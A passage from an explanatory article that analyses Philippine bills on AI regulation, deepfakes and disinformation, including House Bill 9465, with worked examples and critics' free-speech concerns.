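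On jobs, FMA proposes a surcharge on heavy users of AI computing to pay for a welfare fund. Its participants said one outsourcing company had dismissed an estimated 1,500 employees, reportedly in connection with AI monitoring. Notice and retraining would offer limited help if dismissals on that scale became common.

On 30 October the working group was still consolidating the bills, so the substitute had not reached a vote of the full House. Two weeks later Marcos created his own National AI Council by executive order. A House think tank had recommended such an order as a temporary measure until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov't to issue EO on AI regulation*. Congress must now decide how a Commission under DICT would relate to the President's council.

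### One loan application under two bills

Suppose a lending app uses machine learning to score applicants on their repayment history, phone data and address, and rejects a market vendor who asked for P30,000.

Under House Bill 13, the lender should have tested the system before using it and checked whether some groups did worse than others. It should also have guarded against proxies, details that stand in for a protected trait, as an address can for religion. These duties apply regardless of risk, so a film recommendation service would have them too. The vendor could demand an explanation, ask for a human to reconsider the application and complain to the Board. The Board could then subpoena documents and send auditors, but it could impose a fine only if all six members agreed.

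Criminal charges would probably fail, since one wrongful refusal is hard to call "indiscriminate". The ban on social scoring wouldn't help the vendor either, even if the lender used her Facebook friends to judge her, because the lender would be rating her credit and not her influence.

The July version of the substitute bill would treat the same system as high-risk because it decides on loans. The lender, unlike the film service, would have to register it and pass safety checks. A new lender could start in the sandbox, where the vendor might be one of the test customers.

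Her personal rights are less certain. The Manila Times describes the bill of rights as covering "every AI user", whereas House Bill 13 covers "every Filipino". If the final text protected only users, the lender might argue that it, not she, was the user. Until the new Commission met its readiness requirements, she would have to take her complaint to an existing regulator such as the National Privacy Commission.

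## The deepfake and disinformation bills and the dispute over free expression

Unlike the AI bills, which would place duties mostly on companies and public agencies, the deepfake and disinformation bills would apply to anyone who posts a video or a claim online. Several also carry much longer prison terms.

The deepfake bills respond to real abuse. The actress Angel Aquino told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that being targeted with deepfake pornography "was dehumanizing". Rappler's deepfake explainer on MEXC also names President Marcos, Senator Bam Aquino, the businessman Ramon Ang and the journalists Karen Davila and Karmina Constantino among the targets of manipulated content. According to the explanatory note to House Bill 250, in Policy Observatory's *An Act to Combat the Malicious Use of Deepfake Technology* (2025), 95 to 96% of online deepfakes are pornographic and made without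 consent.

### What the deepfake bills have in common

Rappler covers 11 House bills (250, 2312, 3214, 3425, 3823, 5558, 6539, 6632, 7584, 7903 and 8773) and Senate Bills 758 and 1714, but leaves out House Bill 807, the Take It Down Act. That bill would criminalise making or sharing sexual images without consent and set up a government-run removal system, according to Manila Bulletin's *Nazal bill outlaws AI generated NSFW content for sextortion harassment* (2025).

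According to Rappler, every bill requires written, informed consent from the person a deepfake depicts. The bills exempt satire, news, art and teaching if the maker discloses that the material is artificial. They define malicious use mainly by intent, such as intent to defraud, defame or incite violence. DICT and the Department of Justice would usually lead enforcement, often with the National Privacy Commission. House Bill 8773 would also have deputies of the film and television classification board look for suspected deepfakes on public platforms.

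The Senate bills have the most detailed disclosure rules. A video would need a spoken statement, a written statement displayed at the top of the picture throughout, and a visible link or icon. Audio longer than two minutes would need another spoken warning in each additional two-minute period, so a ten-minute comedy sketch would need about five warnings.

Rappler's claim about consent is wrong for at least one bill. In the text that Policy Observatory published, House Bill 250 treats written consent as an exemption and does not require it for every deepfake. Its main offence is creating or distributing a harmful deepfake "without proper disclosure". A man who posted a fake nude video of a colleague and labelled it as AI-made would not commit that offence. Prosecutors could still argue that he defamed her, but the bill handles the most common form of abuse badly.

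### Where they differ

Brian Raymund Yamsuan, a congressman from Parañaque, wrote House Bill 3214, the trademark bill, according to Asia IP's *Bill in Philippines urges people to register their likeness as trademarks* (2025). The bill covers a person's face, body and voice. Trademarks identify who is selling a product, so registration might help a celebrity whose face appears in advertisements, but it would do little for a student in a fake nude image. She could still ask the platform to remove the image, because the bill gives that right to anyone depicted without consent, as Manila Bulletin's *Solon eyes law to protect Pinoys from deepfake scams* (2025) reported.

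House Bill 6632 treats identity as property. People would have "exclusive control" over their name, face, voice and likeness from birth until 50 years after death, and could withdraw consent at any time. After they died, their estate or surviving relatives would take over that control. If the law covered people who are already dead, the family of Ferdinand Marcos Sr., who died in 1989, would control his likeness until 2039. A documentary maker could rely on the exemptions only if the use was not "malicious", and the family could contest that in court.

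House Bill 7903 has the heaviest penalties. A harmful deepfake without disclosure would carry a fine of P2 million to P5 million and 6 to 12 years in prison, and using one to defame, deceive, defraud or incite violence would carry up to P10 million and 20 years. House Bill 250 has the same ranges, though a judge could choose a fine alone. Its prison term for defamation by deepfake starts at 12 years, well above the maximum Ressa faces for cyber libel.

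House Bill 6539 would require internet providers to block or filter all websites "relating to the creation and use of unlawful deepfake materials". Providers generally can't see which page a customer opens on an encrypted site, so they would have to block the whole site. That might be reasonable for a site that only makes fake nudes, but blocking a general image generator or a social network would cut off millions of lawful users because others misused it.

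House Bill 3425 would apply abroad when a malicious deepfake harms a Filipino or aims to influence Philippine elections. Many scams come from outside the country, but the Philippines would need a foreign government's help to arrest the people behind them. It could hardly count on that help against a network like the apparently Russian one that faked Ressa's Bitcoin endorsement.

Two other details in the explainer are doubtful. Rappler says platforms would have "24 hours to 28 hours" to remove content, but 28 is probably a slip for 48. House Bill 250 sets no deadline, and the upper figure is unconfirmed for the other bills.

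Rappler also wrote that amendments to the Safe Spaces Act, the law against gender-based sexual harassment, "were passed in January 2025". Only the Senate had passed them, by 23 votes to none, according to GMA News' *Senate OKs tougher Safe Spaces Act vs. AI use for harassment*. That Congress ended a few months later. Newsbytes.PH's *House panel pushes tougher rules vs. online abuse, deepfakes* (2026) reported that a House committee was still discussing amendments to the Act in April 2026, including a right for victims to request takedowns. Victims therefore could not yet rely on the protection that Rappler's sentence implies.

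### From "fake news" to disinformation

Rappler's round-up of social media bills, also on MEXC, includes 10 House bills on elections and a larger group on false content. House Bill 4562 shows how broad the early drafts were. It defines fake news as false or misleading information spread "deliberately and maliciously" that "may sow confusion", among other effects. It would ban coordinated campaigns that discredit democratic institutions, and opposition parties could easily face that accusation.

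Some election bills have similar problems. House Bills 657 and 7326 would require online campaign material to be truthful and not to cast doubt on the integrity of the electoral process. A candidate who published good evidence of vote-buying could break the second rule even though the material was truthful. The bills would also limit the targeting of political advertisements to age, gender and location, but would not regulate private citizens' opinions. House Bill 8734 would let a new unit in the Commission on Elections (Comelec) order deepfakes, false election schedules and incitement removed within 24 hours.

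In May 2026, the House public information committee merged 17 bills on false information into the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act. Majority Leader Sandro Marcos, the President's eldest son, is its lead author. The merged bill drops the term "fake news" and defines disinformation instead. Rappler described the changes in *Sandro Marcos’ anti-disinfo bill is revised but fears linger* (2026), which MEXC reposted without a byline, so the writer is unconfirmed. Rappler numbers it House Bill 9645, but Manila Bulletin and other outlets print 9465, which is almost certainly right.

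### What House Bill 9465 would punish

The main offence covers people who publish, spread, finance, direct or materially assist false information. According to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026), the accused must have known the information was false or shown "reckless disregard" for the truth, and must have specifically intended to cause verifiable public harm or a serious threat to national security. The penalty is 6 to 12 years in prison and a fine of P500,000 to P2 million.

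The bill's idea of public harm is narrower than "confusion". Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) quotes the bill as requiring "material" and "concrete" harm, such as a risk to life, measurable economic damage or the obstruction of critical services, including essential government functions.

It is less clear whether any harm has to occur. Lordan Suan, the committee's chairman, told the House that the offence needs a "demonstrable nexus" to public harm or a security threat. But the clause that Human Rights Watch quotes mentions only *intent* to cause harm. That wording alone would allow a prosecutor to charge someone over a post that nobody believed.

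Separate provisions cover troll farms and bot networks, covert foreign influence, and the impersonation of public bodies, media organisations or real people. Another covers releasing AI-made or altered media without adequate disclosure, if the person releasing it knew it was deceptive and intended to cause public harm or a security threat.

The bill's long list of protected speech includes criticism of officials, satire, investigative reporting, whistleblowing and academic work. Liking or sharing a post is not a crime unless prosecutors prove that the person knowingly took part with the required intent. The bill also protects good-faith errors that the speaker later corrects.

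Platforms would have to open a Philippine office, label paid political content, publish annual transparency reports and let users appeal removals. Those reaching at least 10% of the population each month, roughly 11 million people, would also need yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and would have to give approved researchers access to data. Fines would range from P1 million to P10 million. For grave or repeated violations, the largest platforms could be fined up to 6% of their annual Philippine revenue.

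The committee report was approved on the morning of 26 May, and the full House passed the bill on second reading that night, before the text was on the House website. The bill passed third reading on 3 June by 286 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). Members had a week between the two votes to study the text, but could no longer amend it.

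### An unlabelled parody 30 days before an election

A comedian posts an AI-made video of a candidate for mayor singing about the bribes she takes. He doesn't label it. Most viewers get the joke, but a few think she really sang it.

House Bill 3425 has a category for political deepfakes within 60 days of an election that are made with intent either to deceive voters or to injure the candidate's reputation. A comedian who uses a deepfake to make a candidate look corrupt may not want to fool anyone, but the bill would probably still cover him if he didn't disclose the deepfake, because the satire exemptions depend on disclosure.

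House Bill 5558 exempts parody unless the imitation is misinformation that "may cause concrete harm" to interests such as reputation. A candidate imitated in a parody would point to the viewers who believed it as evidence of harm, and would not have to show that she lost any votes.

The result under House Bill 7903 depends on how closely it follows House Bill 250. If the texts match, he loses the satire exemption because the video has no label, and he faces 6 to 12 years if a court finds that he meant to deceive or harm. If the court finds that he used the video to defame her, he faces 12 to 20 years. If he had no harmful intent, he still broke the duty to label, but House Bill 250 sets no penalty for that alone.

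He is safest under House Bill 9465. The bill protects satire, and damage to one candidate's reputation does not resemble its examples of public harm. A prosecutor could still cite the missing label, because a separate safeguard covers humour only when it is "clearly identified" as such. The case against him would be much stronger if the singing candidate announced that voting had moved to the following day, since that could obstruct an election.

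So the bill that has drawn the most protest would treat this comedian better than three deepfake bills that have attracted far less attention.

### Does proof of intent prevent abuse?

The sponsors defend the bill mainly by citing its high threshold. Suan argued that it "does not punish falsehood alone". Antonino Roman III, a Bataan congressman who also defended the bill in the chamber, said doing too little would leave malicious actors free to cause real harm. Nikko Balbedina, an editor at the news site PressOne.ph, sat on the working group that helped draft the bill and acknowledges "significant" improvements. He also supports action against troll networks, but thinks the prison terms make the law easy to use against critics.

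Renee Co, who represents the youth party Kabataan, described how this might happen. Protesters accuse an official of corruption and block his office, and he says the accusation is false. A prosecutor could then claim they spread a falsehood to obstruct a government function. The protesters would have good defences, since the bill protects criticism of officials and "legitimate political organizing". A careful judge would probably acquit them if they had any real basis for the accusation.

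But the acquittal might come years later. Antonio Tinio of the teachers' party ACT warned of a "chilling effect" from the cost of such cases. His party and Co's have long faced red-tagging, the practice of publicly linking critics to the communist insurgency. Roman replied that nothing stops anyone from filing frivolous suits under any law. That is true, but a frivolous speech case can also deter other people from discussing public affairs, which a false accusation of theft usually doesn't. Congress could reduce the danger by letting judges dismiss weak speech cases early, as Philippine court rules already do for suits meant to silence environmental campaigners.

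Suan's broader reply was that if government "cannot be trusted to implement its own laws", no statute would survive. That answers a general distrust of officials, but it is less convincing here because the government is often the subject of the disputed statement and would also be prosecuting the speaker. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, told Cepeda (2026), in *Fake news bill in Philippines*, that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 also set a demanding test of intent, and that the authorities have since used it against government critics.

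Journalists also disagree with the sponsors about the exemptions. Karol Ilagan, who chairs the journalism department at the University of the Philippines Diliman, argued that a list of protected activities can't guarantee freedom of expression, because that freedom belongs to people in general. Carlo Nazareno of Democracy.net.ph found a provision that would treat being a "media personality" as an aggravating circumstance, according to IFEX's *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom* (2026), a statement by the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility. That provision is hard to reconcile with Speaker Faustino Dy III's assurance that the bill does not punish journalism.

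The intent test gives even less protection against removals. Very large platforms would have to coordinate with DICT on takedown requests, and the sponsors confirmed in debate that anyone, including the government, could make one, Human Rights Watch reported. Because these requests are made outside a prosecution, nobody would need to prove intent to a judge before a platform removed a post. A platform facing a fine of 6% of its revenue would have good reason to comply when in doubt. The user could appeal, but DICT would accredit the outside bodies that hear such disputes.

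DICT would also approve the researchers who get access to platform data. Roman said independent fact-checkers, not these researchers, would verify content. That addresses Co's worry about researchers favouring certain narratives, but DICT would still have influence over platforms. Tinio would prefer a regulator with at least a "semblance of autonomy".

Requiring proof of intent and harm would therefore make wrongful convictions less likely, but it would do little to prevent wrongful charges or the quiet removal of content. The sponsors could partly fix this by deleting "reckless disregard" and requiring a court order for government takedown requests.

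### Regulating platforms instead of content

Many critics want Congress to drop the speech offences and regulate how platforms distribute and profit from content. The Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility lists platform accountability, media literacy and a freedom of information law as alternatives. Balbedina would start teaching media literacy in the first years of school.

Philippine constitutional law also supports this approach. Courts are strictest with rules that restrict speech because of its message, and more lenient with content-neutral rules, which govern how, when or where people communicate. The Supreme Court discussed this distinction in *Chavez v. Gonzales* (2008), when it ruled against official warnings to broadcasters over recordings of an alleged election-rigging call. The Gonzales in that case was the justice secretary, not the Rappler journalist.

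A public archive of political advertisements is close to content-neutral because it treats true and false advertisements alike. Limits on targeting are too, as is House Bill 7300's requirement that platforms describe their ranking algorithms. Senate Bill 1441 is not, because it would give accredited news a "presumption of credibility". UNTV News reported that Senator Robinhood Padilla's Senate Bill 1490 is aimed at the money and organisation behind troll farms. This would put more pressure on the people who pay for disinformation than on those who repeat it.

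House Bill 9465 already contains much of this alternative. Its platform rules resemble the EU's Digital Services Act, which also uses a 10% threshold, a 6% limit on fines and vetted researchers. But the EU law creates no new speech crimes, and it requires independent national regulators to coordinate its enforcement. If Congress kept the platform rules and had an independent body enforce them, it could remove the prison terms for false statements and still learn who funds political campaigns online.

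Daduya thinks the bill gives social media companies a "liability shield" that makes it nearly impossible to hold them responsible for spreading lies. Arlene Brosas, a former congresswoman, fears that heavy fines would lead companies to remove lawful posts. Congress could address both concerns by fining platforms for failing to disclose or assess risks, rather than for individual posts they leave up.

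### After the House vote

The bill has met more resistance outside Congress than it did in the House. By August, 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists had signed a statement against it. Sandro Marcos called the concerns "actually very valid" on 27 July but said "we are not here to censor anyone". Cepeda reported that the responsible Senate committee had no chairman after a change of leadership in June and had not begun discussing the bills by 10 August.

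The Senate version could be harsher. It would create a Digital Media Integrity Council, made up mostly of executive agencies, that could order content removed within 48 hours if it found a "sufficient basis" for a complaint. Nazareno argues the Supreme Court has already ruled that such removals require a court order.

The House suffrage committee has since approved a separate, merged bill on social media and AI in election campaigns, subject to changes in style, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *Regulasyon sa social media at AI sa eleksyon, aprubado na sa komite* (2026) on 27 November. The chairman, Zia Alonto Adiong, who said he had been a target of fake news, wants rules in place before the 2028 elections. Comelec is studying whether to make AI-driven falsehoods about candidates an election offence that could lead to disqualification. Comelec is constitutionally independent of the executive,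 which addresses one of the critics' objections, but rival candidates would have an incentive to file complaints.
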